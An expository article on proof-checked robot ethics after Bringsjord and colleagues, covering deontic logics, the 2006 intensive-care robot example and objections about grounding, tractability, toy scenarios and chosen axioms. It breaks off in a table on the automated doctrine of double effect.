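# Objections to Proof-Checked Robot Ethics: Grounding, Tractability, Toy Scenarios and Chosen Axioms

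## What a proof-checked robot is and what critics object to

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to make computers and robots act in morally acceptable ways. One approach, logicist machine ethics, gives the machine explicit rules in a formal logic and has it reason from them. Since the mid-2000s, Selmer Bringsjord and his collaborators at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have argued for a strict version of this approach, the proof-checked robot, which may perform an action only if a proof shows that the action is permissible.

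In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) began by asking how people can ensure that robots in hospitals or on battlefields always behave correctly. They also asked how people can know this ahead of time, for reasons that can be stated in plain English, and how they can know that the robots will keep to the particular ethical code their human overseers selected. Pessimists such as the computer scientist Bill Joy had answered that nobody can. Bringsjord and his colleagues replied that people can, if they let a robot act only when a proof shows that the action is ethically permissible. The proof must be in a deontic logic, a logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, that humans have chosen.

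### A small proof

Suppose a household robot has an umbrella in its hands that the family borrowed from a neighbour, and the family's rule is that borrowed things ought to go back. In symbols the rule is

∀x (Borrowed(x) → O Returned(x))

Borrowed and Returned are predicates, symbols for properties. The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", and the quantifier ∃x means "there is at least one x". The arrow means "if … then". The letter O is a modal operator, a symbol that turns a statement into a claim about that statement, and here it means "it ought to be that". A second formula, Borrowed(umbrella), records a fact about the situation. Both formulas are axioms, statements taken as given in the reasoning.

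A proof is a chain of steps from the axioms, each of which follows a fixed rule. The first step substitutes the umbrella for x, which gives "if the umbrella is borrowed, it ought to be returned." By the second axiom, the umbrella is borrowed, so O Returned(umbrella) follows. Standard deontic logic, the simplest system that Bringsjord and colleagues discuss, also has the axiom O P → ¬O¬P, which means that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not also obligatory. The robot therefore has no obligation to prevent the umbrella's return. In this logic, an act is permissible if there is no obligation against it, so the robot may go and return the umbrella.

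The proof did not involve looking at the umbrella. If the neighbour had given it away, the second axiom would be false, but every step of the proof would still be correct.

### The method, stage by stage

Bringsjord's slides for a talk that same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), reduced the method to four steps: overseers select a theory, principles and rules; someone formalizes the selection; someone mechanizes the resulting logic; and every action then needs a proof. The paper gives more detail, which matters later because the objections apply to different stages.

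First, the overseers choose an ethical code. It can be utilitarian, Kantian, a form of divine command theory, or a mix of these. Bringsjord and colleagues, who take no side among ethical theories, imagine combining a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses with a duty-based rule on mercy killing. The code also needs specific rules for the workplace, such as a list that classes each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

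The second stage is formalization, in which somebody translates the code into formulas of a chosen logic. This is necessary because philosophers would normally write the code in English, which robots could not work from in 2006, when the proposal was written.

Third, the designers add two sets of axioms that contain no ethics. One contains general truths, such as the rule that if moment A is later than moment B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C. The other describes the place where the robot works, down to the hospital's floor plan.

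The query comes fourth. For every meaningful action, the robot needs a proof that the action is at least permissible. A program called a prover searches for this proof, while a model finder searches for a counterexample, a situation in which all the axioms hold but the formula to be proved does not. If the model finder finds one, no proof exists. Failing to find a prohibition is not enough, since that does not prove the action is permissible.

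Finally, when the automatic techniques give no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults humans because, as Bringsjord put it in his slides, machines are "such dim reasoners". The humans use an interactive system to send queries to provers and model finders and reason about the answers. The authors therefore want proofs in natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption, follows it through and then discharges it, much as mathematicians do on paper. Many provers instead use resolution, whose output hardly anyone outside the specialty can read.

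Robots engineered in this way should take only permissible actions and should perform all relevant obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available. A robot that never moved could meet the first requirement in many settings. The second is harder to meet because the robot has to discover its duties as well as check its plans.

### Why proof and not testing

Bringsjord and colleagues base the case for this machinery on trust, and they see only two ways to establish that software deserves it. In the inductive way, engineers run the software on test cases and call it trustworthy if it keeps doing well. In the deductive way, they look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Induction is unreliable because software can pass every test and still behave badly later. Bringsjord's slides include the line "Enumerative induction will get us killed." With a valid proof,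 the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

The paper gives two supporting reasons for using logic. First, ethicists since Aristotle have stated their theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and reasoned over them, so ethics is already in a form close to logic. Second, logic has served computer science well. The authors say they do not see another approach that could succeed, but they do not claim that none could.

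### From "ought" to belief and intention

Standard deontic logic is too weak for the job, as Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not represent agents or actions. O P means that P ought to be the case, but does not specify who ought to bring it about. Their worked example, two robots in an intensive-care unit, therefore uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty with operators for "this agent sees to it that" and "this agent ought to see to it that". Even this logic cannot express Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, because the law covers every harmful state of affairs and so requires a quantifier over states of affairs.

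There is a worse difficulty, which the authors list first among the threats to their own program. Humans who work with robots will sometimes fail in their duties, and standard deontic logic breaks down when they do. The example goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he will.
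3. If Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not perform the surgery.

The situation is ordinary, but lines 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The axiom from the umbrella example rules out both being true, so the result is a contradiction. In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, so a robot with these four axioms could prove any action permissible, including the worst one available to it.

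The group's later logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), deals with duties of this kind by tying each one to a situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give a primer on it. At the core is the event calculus, an existing set of first-order axioms about what happens when and which conditions hold as a result. First-order logic is the logic of predicates and quantifiers, without modal operators. On top of this core DCEC has operators for states of mind, communication and duty, and nearly all of them carry the name of an agent and a time:

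| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ, where φ says that some condition holds |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, given situation φ, a is under an obligation that χ |

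In the last line, χ states that some action happens, or does not happen, at some time. A prohibition is an obligation that the action not happen. The household robot's duty becomes O(robot, now, Borrowed(umbrella), χ), where χ is "the robot returns the umbrella this evening". The operators also nest, so the calculus can express that the robot knows the neighbour believes the umbrella is lost. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that giving an obligation two parts, a situation and an action, blocks the standard list of contradictions that arise with the plain "ought".

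Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. An agent knows whatever it perceives and believes whatever it knows, and whatever it knows is true. Perception is therefore infallible inside the calculus. For example, if the robot perceives that the umbrella is on the hook, then the umbrella is on the hook. If one agent tells another something, the hearer may conclude only that the speaker believes it. Under another rule, an agent that has an obligation in a situation forms the corresponding intention if it believes both that it has the obligation and that the situation obtains. The agents are idealized in that they know everything that follows from what they know.

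The primer uses a murder case to argue against treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate in first-order logic. An investigator knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe. Moe owns the knife. These three statements can all be true together. But first-order logic lets one swap any two names for the same thing, so one can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" in the first statement and conclude that the investigator knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the second statement. Logicians call a context intensional (with an s) when such swaps can turn a true statement into a false one. Knowledge, belief and intention all create intensional contexts, so a code that depends on what an agent knew or meant to do needs a logic that blocks the swap.

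The overall method has changed little. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) is a joint paper by researchers who disagree, and in it Bringsjord and Govindarajulu restate the method as "The Four Steps": pick a theory and a code, automate the reasoning, build the reasoning into the robot's operating system, and install the result in a machine. The third step is the newest. Safeguards that sit above the operating system and cover only obviously dangerous abilities would be quicker to engineer, but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think these leave room for unforeseen misconduct and for cybercriminals. They therefore want all of the agent's code to comply with an ethical layer underneath.

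### The critics

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. The first reason includes the faults of particular ethical theories. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* recounts his argument that a utilitarian machine might be plausible in a narrow role such as health care, while a far more general one could promote deliberate killing whenever its calculations favoured doing so.

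Critics object to the word "guarantee", which the Rensselaer group has not always used in the same way. Bringsjord and colleagues say they aim to maximize the probability that a robot behaves in a certifiably ethical fashion, a goal Brundage could accept. But they also write that the need for a guarantee grows with the stakes, and in its 2023 restatement the group promises formal guarantees outright. Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good outcomes for society. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede something similar in Nallur and colleagues, where they say that their method by itself does nothing to stop stronger, unethical machines from overpowering the ethical ones.

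Four narrower objections bear on proof-checked robots in particular.

The **grounding** objection concerns the third stage, the axioms that describe the robot's surroundings. Grounding is the connection between a formal symbol and what it is meant to stand for in the world. The prover can establish what follows from Borrowed(umbrella) or Patient(x), but it cannot check that the umbrella is borrowed or that the figure in the bed is a patient. Cameras, microphones and people supply such facts, and all of them make errors. Bringsjord and colleagues did not list this among the threats to their method. They assumed that a description of the domain would be available, and they mentioned robot perception only in passing, as an area where others were already using logic in real time. Eleven years later Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that their formalization had no way to handle uncertainty.

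The **tractability** objection concerns the robot's query to the prover. Full first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any provable formula but may never end if the formula is unprovable. DCEC contains first-order logic, so it has the same problem. A robot waiting for an answer cannot tell a long search from an endless one, so in practice somebody has to set a time limit, after which the case goes to a human. Even when a proof exists, the prover may find it too late for the robot to act.

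Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the tractability objection in 2006, when they wrote of a "legendarily strong tension" between how much a logic can express and how fast a machine can reason in it. They replied that ethical codes are small. They estimated that the code, the general truths and the description of the domain would together come to no more than four million formulas, which existing systems could already handle fast enough, and they noted that provers kept improving. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later still expected to "run into efficiency issues", but they were cautiously optimistic because people who verify software face the same difficulty and manage it.

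Other researchers have tried to make the worry exact. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics (2023)* goes beyond Brundage's informal treatment and classifies moral problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2014)* describes a dilemma that no algorithm can resolve correctly in every case, however long it runs. A guard, human or robot, holds a programmer who has written the code for a control device. The guard must eventually release her to install it if the code works fully, but must keep her in custody if it is malicious. The problem arises even though the guard has all the information, chance plays no part, and exactly one of the two choices is right. The limit applies to every computer, whether it runs a prover or a trained neural network, so it counts against guarantees in general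 more than against logic in particular.

**Toy scenarios.** The third complaint concerns the evidence that the stages work together. The published demonstrations take place in micro-worlds, small artificial settings in which the designer supplies every relevant object, fact and action. Bringsjord and colleagues cut their own hospital example down to two actions "to ease exposition". Success in such settings is evidence from test cases, which their argument from trust ranks below proof. The field also lacks a common benchmark. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist who works on verification, observes in Nallur and colleagues that benchmarks for ethical decisions are small ad hoc collections of examples. In the 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues asked whether their method was truly general, but they took this to mean whether humans can put a code into words for a given robot. They left open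 whether a method that works for two actions would work for thousands.

**Chosen axioms.** The last objection concerns the first two stages, choosing a code and formalizing it. A proof shows that an action is permissible if the axioms are true, but not that the axioms are the right ones. Bringsjord and colleagues knew this and considered it a virtue, since the purpose was to let human overseers decide. They also accepted that the method is "impotent" where humans cannot formulate a code, and advised against putting robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

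Critics object to both stages. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* stresses that rival moral theories remain equally defensible, and that some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, deny that any set of principles captures how morally relevant facts combine. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu largely agree about the conflict between theories. They report in Nallur and colleagues that, as far as they can tell from formalizing the main ethical theories, any two of them contradict each other, and that they have no finished solution.

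Dennis's criticism in the same paper is about the translation, and it holds even if everyone accepts the code. Her example is the doctrine of double effect, which allows a harmful side effect if it is not intended, is not the means to the good effect and is clearly outweighed. A smart home governed by this principle should switch on the lights when a household has to get out at night. But if the engineers have recorded the electricity the lights use as a harm that the system intends, the principle forbids switching them on, and the lights will stay off even if the prover makes no mistakes.

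## The hospital robots: a proof that depends on the chosen axioms

The 2006 hospital example is small enough to check by hand, so a reader can trace its conclusion to individual axioms. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine two robots, R1 and R2, working overnight in an intensive-care unit in 2020. R1 looks after H1, a trauma patient who depends on life support but should be weaned off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive.

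The example has only two actions, and each would harm a patient. The first, "term", is ending H1's life support without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. The second, "delay", is holding back H2's medication to save money for a hospital that has little. The actions are deliberately unsavoury, to show how a code could protect people from dangerous robots.

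The formulas use the two operators of John Horty's logic. Ought(R1, P) means "R1 ought to see to it that P", and Does(R1, P) means "R1 sees to it that P". The four candidate codes are named J, O, J* and O*, so in this example O is the name of a code and no longer means "ought".

| Code | Formulas | Character |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → Ought(R1, term) | a very harsh utilitarian code for R1 |
| O | O → Ought(R2, ¬delay) | closer to common sense, for R2 |
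| J* | J* → J, and J* → Ought(R2, delay) | extends the harshness of J to R2 |
| O* | O* → O, and O* → Ought(R1, ¬term) | extends the benevolence of O to R1 |

The four possible outcomes are then labeled with a plus sign if they are good and a minus sign if they are bad. Added exclamation marks mean an outcome is even better or worse.

| R1 | R2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the medication | (+!!) |
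| keeps life support on | withholds the medication | (−) |
| ends life support | gives the medication | (−!) |
| ends life support | withholds the medication | (−!!) |

Each row stands for a formula. The top row, for example, is (Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay)) → (+!!), where ∧ means "and". The table uses symbols such as (+!!) instead of numbers because numbers might suggest a utilitarian measurement of outcomes.

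Another axiom is that each robot does whatever it ought to do. In simplified form, it is Ought(R, P) → Does(R, P), where R is either robot.

### Why only O* yields the best outcome

For each code, the authors suppose that it is in force and ask whether (+!!) follows. For O* the proof takes seven lines:

1. O*, by supposition.
2. O, from line 1 and O* → O.
3. Ought(R2, ¬delay), from line 2 and the formula for O.
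4. Ought(R1, ¬term), from line 1 and the second formula for O*.
5. Does(R2, ¬delay), from line 3 and the axiom of obedience.
6. Does(R1, ¬term), from line 4 and the axiom of obedience.
7. (+!!), from lines 5 and 6 and the top row of the outcome table.

Code O alone gives the duty in line 3 and the action in line 5, but it puts no duty on R1. R2 could give the medication while R1 ends life support. Every axiom would still hold, but the outcome would be (−!), so (+!!) cannot follow from O.

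With J, the axioms imply that R1 ends life support but don't determine what R2 does. The same situation is again a counterexample. J* implies J, so R1 still ends life support, and the second formula of J* makes R2 withhold the medication, which leads to (−!!).

The answer "no" to these three queries means that no proof of (+!!) exists, which is weaker than a proof that (+!!) is false. No axiom rules out two labels applying to the same outcome, so even under J* a prover could not show that the night failed to turn out for the best. People who read the labels assume that they exclude each other because of what the plus and minus signs mean to them.

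Other researchers have checked the negative answers with different tools. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) restated the example in standard deontic logic, the simpler system without agents, and used a prover called Hyper to test whether sets of formulas could be true together. The tests confirmed that J, J* and O do not guarantee (+!!). Because the 2014 version reused the original's four codes and the formulas that rate the robots' actions, its agreement with the original is good evidence that the inferences are correct, but it cannot support the ratings. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) also used Hyper to reason about ethical codes for robots in standard deontic logic, and notes that this reasoning could be added to any application that already runs the prover.

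### What the designers supplied

The designers wrote all eleven formulas in the example: six for the codes, four for the outcomes and one for obedience. The code labels add no moral content, and the proof for O* would work just as well with any other label. The formulas also leave out the patients. H1, her strength, H2's pain and the five people waiting for organs appear only in the English story, while the formulas given to the prover name only two robots and two actions.

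The outcome ranking matters more, because it determines which code comes out best. The paper's general method calls for a proof that each action is permissible, but here the queries compare whole codes. Overseers make this comparison before the robots start work, and the paper adds that they will "hopefully" have required O*.

The obedience axiom has the least support. Horty's logic does not imply that agents do what they ought to do. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates a language for this family of logics with a cyclist in London who ought to ride on the left, and could, but chooses not to. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore had to add obedience as a separate axiom, which they called a "natural and key assumption".

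The paper's version of the axiom is more complicated than the simplified one above. It covers only "stringent" obligations, in which a robot is obligated to see to it that it is obligated to do something. The codes state plain obligations, so the proof also needs the premise that these are stringent, and the paper describes the proofs as easy on that assumption. The paper adds that the axiom has the same form as a known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But that theorem holds because of what possibility and necessity mean in the relevant logic, so sharing its form does not make a formula about duty and action true.

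The axiom might still be true of a particular robot. Engineers could build R1 to carry out every duty it derives, and then test it or verify its control software. The evidence that R1 obeys would then come from this engineering work, not from the hospital proof, which assumes that the robots obey.

The assumption also causes trouble when it fails. Suppose that O* is in force and a fault makes R1 end life support anyway. If someone records this as a new fact, the axioms imply both that life support has ended and that it has not. The prover could then use that contradiction to prove (+!!), the best outcome, just after the patient's death. The paper partly acknowledges the difficulty, stating that its approach so far makes no provision for situations that are already fundamentally immoral.

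### Changing one label

Suppose the overseers of another hospital care only about the number of lives saved and the money spent. Ending H1's life support kills one patient and saves five, and withholding H2's medication saves money. The overseers therefore change the label of the outcome in which both happen from (−!!) to (+!!!), which ranks it above every other outcome, and leave the remaining ten formulas unchanged. They then ask which code leads to (+!!!).

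1. J*, by supposition.
2. J, from line 1 and J* → J.
3. Ought(R1, term), from line 2 and the formula for J.
4. Ought(R2, delay), from line 1 and the second formula for J*.
5. Does(R1, term), from line 3 and obedience.
6. Does(R2, delay), from line 4 and obedience.
7. (+!!!), from lines 5 and 6 and the relabelled outcome.

This proof is as long as the one for O*, uses the same rules and is just as valid. O* now fails the query, because robots that keep life support on and give the medication satisfy all its formulas without producing (+!!!). If these overseers follow the paper's procedure of trying each code and adopting the one that secures the best outcome, they will install J*.

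Bringsjord and colleagues would not be surprised by this, since they mention that some other code could make it obligatory to take a patient's organs, and they want robots to follow whichever code their overseers give them. The method is meant to make robots comply with that code, and in this example it does, given the axiom of obedience. But the title of their paper calls the robots "ethically correct", and a robot under J* would fit that description only if J* were a correct code, which the overseers have to judge without help from the proof.

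Choosing a code by its outcomes also favours people who already judge codes by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill H1 whatever the ranking would reject J* without consulting the table. The general method allows overseers to do this, since they may simply select O*, but the example selects the code by searching for the best outcome.

Lokhorst (2011) proposed that designers of ethical robots should also automate reasoning about moral reasoning, so that robots could to some extent examine their own standards. The comparison of four codes in the hospital, which Bringsjord and colleagues call meta-reasoning, is a simple case. But a robot needs a standard for comparing codes, and in the hospital that standard is the outcome ranking, which is another set of axioms chosen by people.

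### The logic is a choice too

Overseers who agree on a code must still pick a logic for it, and the choice affects what follows from the code. Chisholm's case of the surgeon, written in symbols, shows exactly which axioms produce the contradiction. Let s stand for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will". In standard deontic logic, where Ought names no agent, the case is:

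1. Ought(s)
2. Ought(s → t)
3. ¬s → Ought(¬t)
4. ¬s

One axiom of this logic is Ought(P → Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q)), which lets an obligation pass along an obligatory conditional. The contradiction then takes four more lines:

5. Ought(s) → Ought(t), from line 2 by that axiom.
6. Ought(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ought(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬Ought(¬t), from line 6, by the axiom that opposite obligations cannot both hold.

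Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In 2006 the authors knew of deontic logics that could handle such cases and were working to adapt and mechanize them.

A two-place operator avoids the contradiction by attaching each duty to a condition. Ought(Q | P) means "given P, it ought to be that Q". Line 2 becomes Ought(t | s) and line 3 becomes Ought(¬t | ¬s), while the duty to operate holds in every situation. If a conditional duty takes effect only when its condition is true, then only the duty not to tell takes effect, because Jones does not operate. He has broken the duty to operate and still has the duty not to tell, and no contradiction follows. The deontic cognitive event calculus has a rule of this sort for forming intentions.

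The two-place version has the drawback of blocking a plausible inference. On the evening before the operation, Jones ought to operate, and if he operates he ought to tell the patient. It seems to follow that he ought to be planning to tell the patient. Standard deontic logic allows that conclusion, but the two-place version does not, because the surgery is not yet a fact. A designer could add a rule that lets a duty take effect when its condition ought to be true, but without some restriction on that rule, the contradiction returns.

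Plain duties raise a less dramatic problem, known as Ross's paradox. If you ought to mail a letter, standard deontic logic implies that you ought to mail it or burn it. The conditional "if you mail it, you mail it or burn it" is provable, and whatever is provable is obligatory. The axiom about conditionals then extends the duty to mail the letter into a duty to mail it or burn it. According to the survey *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*, most researchers blame the way natural language uses "or", and they tend to dismiss the paradoxes in general as effects of simplification in traditional deontic logic. That is a reasonable answer for a logician, but an engineer who hands a robot's derived duties to a planner still has to make sure that the planner does not treat the weaker duty as permission to burn letters.

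Even the operators in the hospital example involve some ethical theory. Horty's "ought" compares an agent's choices by the value of what they lead to, and Bringsjord and colleagues call his logic utilitarian. The logic is less closely tied to utilitarianism than that label suggests, because Lyon and van Berkel have shown how to translate Horty's models into equivalent ones that do not refer to utilities. A Kantian could therefore use the operator, but would first have to check that its rules of inference were acceptable.

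Some researchers have made the choice of axioms part of the engineering. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework for designing both deontic logics and the normative theories written in them. A designer can then treat a paradox as a fault in a draft logic and revise the draft, though somebody still has to decide which conclusions count as faults.

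### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Computer scientists knew about the gap between a proof and the thing it concerns long before anyone proposed proof-checked robots. Program verification uses proofs to show that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software should do. In 1985 the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that such a proof relates a program to a model of the world, while the program acts on the world itself. Every model leaves things out, and no proof inside the model can show that the omissions are harmless. His example was the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon.

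Another philosopher, James Fetzer, made the stronger claim in 1988 that nobody can verify a running program in the full sense of the word, even in principle. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so one can prove things about it mathematically, but a program running on a machine is a physical process. Fetzer held that only experience can establish what a physical process will do.

Bringsjord replied to Fetzer in 2015, granting that physical processes are unreliable but arguing that Fetzer's position refutes itself. Writing or following an argument against verification also relies on a physical process, in a brain or on paper. If the unreliability of such processes defeated every proof about programs, it would defeat Fetzer's argument too.

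This is a good reply to the claim that verification is impossible, and it may well succeed. But Smith's worry remains, because Smith can accept that the prover is perfectly reliable and still question the axioms. Likewise, both seven-line proofs in the hospital example are correct, as a person can confirm in a few minutes, but they lead to opposite instructions for R1. Choosing between them requires looking at the outcome table and considering whether it is right to let H1 die.

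### Errors in verified software

Verified software offers some evidence of how much the gap matters in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system spreads its work and data over several computers, which have to stay in agreement even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. All three systems had computer-checked proofs.

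The researchers read the code and documentation, fed the systems awkward inputs, simulated network and disk faults, and reported what they found to the developers. They counted 16 errors.

| Where the errors lay | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | a server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | a check was always true, so it checked nothing |
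| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | none |

Finding no protocol errors is impressive, because the team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for them. A single year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies and the public use contained 12. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with fewer features and the two searches used different methods. They do conclude that verification made the verified parts more reliable, because a mistake in the code can make a verified part break its specification only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first.

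The unverified parts had no such protection. Nine of the 11 errors in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One of these supports Fetzer's point about physical machines. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code used up the memory set aside for it. The verification had not taken memory use into account.

A more alarming error was in IronFleet's build tool, which read only the verifier's first message and missed a second one that appeared when the prover crashed. After a crash, the tool would accept any program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. The prover did crash in practice, because the developers had shipped it with incompatible libraries.

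These three prototypes are a small sample, and they stored data and had no ethical code. The comparison is still useful because a proof-checked robot's code of ethics serves as its specification, and its sensors and motors lie outside the proof, as the network and disks did. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, warn that ethical control will be "dangerously brittle" at best if designers do not build it into the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues' results give them some support, since the errors clustered where verified code met other code. Moving ethical control into the operating system would shift that boundary but not remove it.

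The study also complicates the group's preference for proof over testing, since testing was one of the main ways these errors were found. Fonseca and colleagues built automated tests that detect 13 of the 16 errors. They recommend testing a proof's assumptions and relying on the proof for the parts it verifies.

### Words with fixed meanings

The remaining specification error led to a disagreement about the word "linearizable". IronFleet's developers had proved that their system was linearizable, meaning roughly that its many servers behave like a single one. Fonseca and colleagues took this to include a guarantee that no request would run twice. They changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the word to include that guarantee, and they added a comment to the code to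 explain this.

Specialists can disagree about what "linearizable" means, so they will certainly disagree about "harm". The philosopher Marcus Arvan builds on this difficulty in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, where he finds fault with three ways of giving a machine the meaning of moral words. If designers fix a strict meaning, the machine will sometimes act in ways that most people find abhorrent, because people apply moral words flexibly. If designers let the machine choose among interpretations, it may find one that excuses terrible acts. If the machine learns the meanings from human behaviour, it will also pick up human failings.

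A proof-checked robot with fixed predicates faces the first of these problems. Designers may try to avoid it by listing exceptions, but Arvan replies that people disagree about what belongs on the list, and that the exceptions would contain words such as "innocent" and "killing", which also need interpreting.

Arvan's main example is GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that derives ethical principles from the judgements of ethicists. In the driving version, harm amounts to a collision, and respect for autonomy means leaving the driver in control. Arvan imagines two families, old friends, driving side by side. One car brakes hard, and a distracted driver is about to hit it from behind and cause a pile-up that could kill six people. Steering into the other family's car would prevent this but kill three children. Arvan says that GenEth would almost certainly steer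 into the children's car, and that many people would be horrified, partly because the program gives no weight to friendship or to the distracted driver's negligence.

He does not report running the program on this case. The principle he quotes also favours staying in the lane and avoiding collisions, so the verdict would depend on how someone scored the two options, and his prediction is less certain than he makes it sound. The more general point, that a fixed definition leaves out things people care about, does not depend on this prediction.

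The hospital is a simpler example. H1 is supposed to come off life support gradually as she recovers, so someone will eventually be right to switch it off for good. The English definition of "term" distinguishes this from killing her for her organs by including the purpose and the lack of authorization, but the formula Ought(R1, ¬term) contains only the word. Whoever connects "term" to the equipment must decide whether it covers the last step of weaning, or a pause of a few seconds to replace a tube. Under a broad definition, O* would keep H1 on the machine after she had recovered, and under a narrow one it could let R1 end her life by a method the definition did not cover.

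Bringsjord and colleagues partly answer this objection by requiring a robot that cannot reach a verdict to stop and consult its overseers. This helps when the axioms leave a question open. If the definition of "term" is clear but wrong, however, the prover will still reach a verdict and the robot will not consult them.

GenEth agreed with a panel of five ethicists on 88 per cent of 24 test questions. Arvan also objects that even 99 per cent would be unacceptable if the remaining cases included something monstrous. This objection favours the Rensselaer group, because advocates of proof say much the same about testing.

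### Axioms that people can inspect

Defenders of explicit axioms can point out that nearly every criticism of the hospital example was possible because the paper printed its formulas. Readers can see the obedience axiom and reject it, or change a label and follow the consequences. They can also catch slips by comparing the formulas with the English explanations. In the preprint, the formula for J* assigns R2 the duty to delay the medication, while the explanation beside it names R1. The formula is evidently the correct version. If somebody had rewritten it to match the English, J* would no longer have led to the worst outcome, and a prover would not have detected the mistake.

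The group's first implementation of Horty's logic could check proofs, but according to Lyon and van Berkel, it had no search procedure that was guaranteed to stop, and it gave no explanation when a search failed. Their own procedure always stops and returns either a proof or a counterexample. They concede that methods like theirs may not suit decisions a machine has to make quickly. Overseers choosing a code in advance have more time, and a counterexample helps them inspect it. The counterexample for code O, in which R1 ends life support, shows which duty is missing.

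Inspection works well for eleven formulas, but a full system could have up to four million by the authors' estimate, too many for a committee to read. Reading also doesn't always reveal what is absent. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the missing promise about duplicate requests was not obvious to them at first. They recommend "negative testing", which means deliberately damaging a system and checking whether verification still passes.

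Overseers could test an ethical code in the same way. Suppose R1 gives H1 the wrong drug but otherwise keeps to O*. The proof of (+!!) still holds, because the outcome formulas mention only life support and pain medication. The overseers could then add an axiom about drugs and test another case.

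## The trolley simulations: how long the proofs take

The hospital proofs are seven lines long and do not mention anyone's beliefs or intentions, so speed was not a concern there. Many moral principles depend on what an agent intends, and a prover needs a richer logic and more time to apply them. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine of double effect and published running times for the simulations and proofs, which give some idea of how long this takes.

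According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine can allow a harm as a side effect even when the same harm would be wrong as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their version on two of the 19 trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues had used in experiments with human subjects. In both, a runaway trolley is heading along track 1 towards two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way in time.

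In the switch scenario, the agent can divert the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the push scenario there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1, where the collision stops the trolley and kills P3. Either action kills one person and saves two, but the doctrine allows the switch and forbids the push, because only the push uses P3's death to save the others.

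### Turning the doctrine into formulas

The event calculus describes a situation by its fluents, conditions that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as dead(P3). An action starts some fluents and ends others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give each fluent a utility, which is −1 for a death and 0 for anything else. They then break the doctrine into separate conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | The action passes if |
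|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden | there is no proof of a prohibition |
| F2 | The net utility, up to a chosen time horizon, is above a threshold | there is a proof |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | there is a proof |
| F3b | The agent does not intend any bad effect | there is no proof of such an intention |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | there is a proof |
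| F5 | The agent would rather not have to act | (omitted) |

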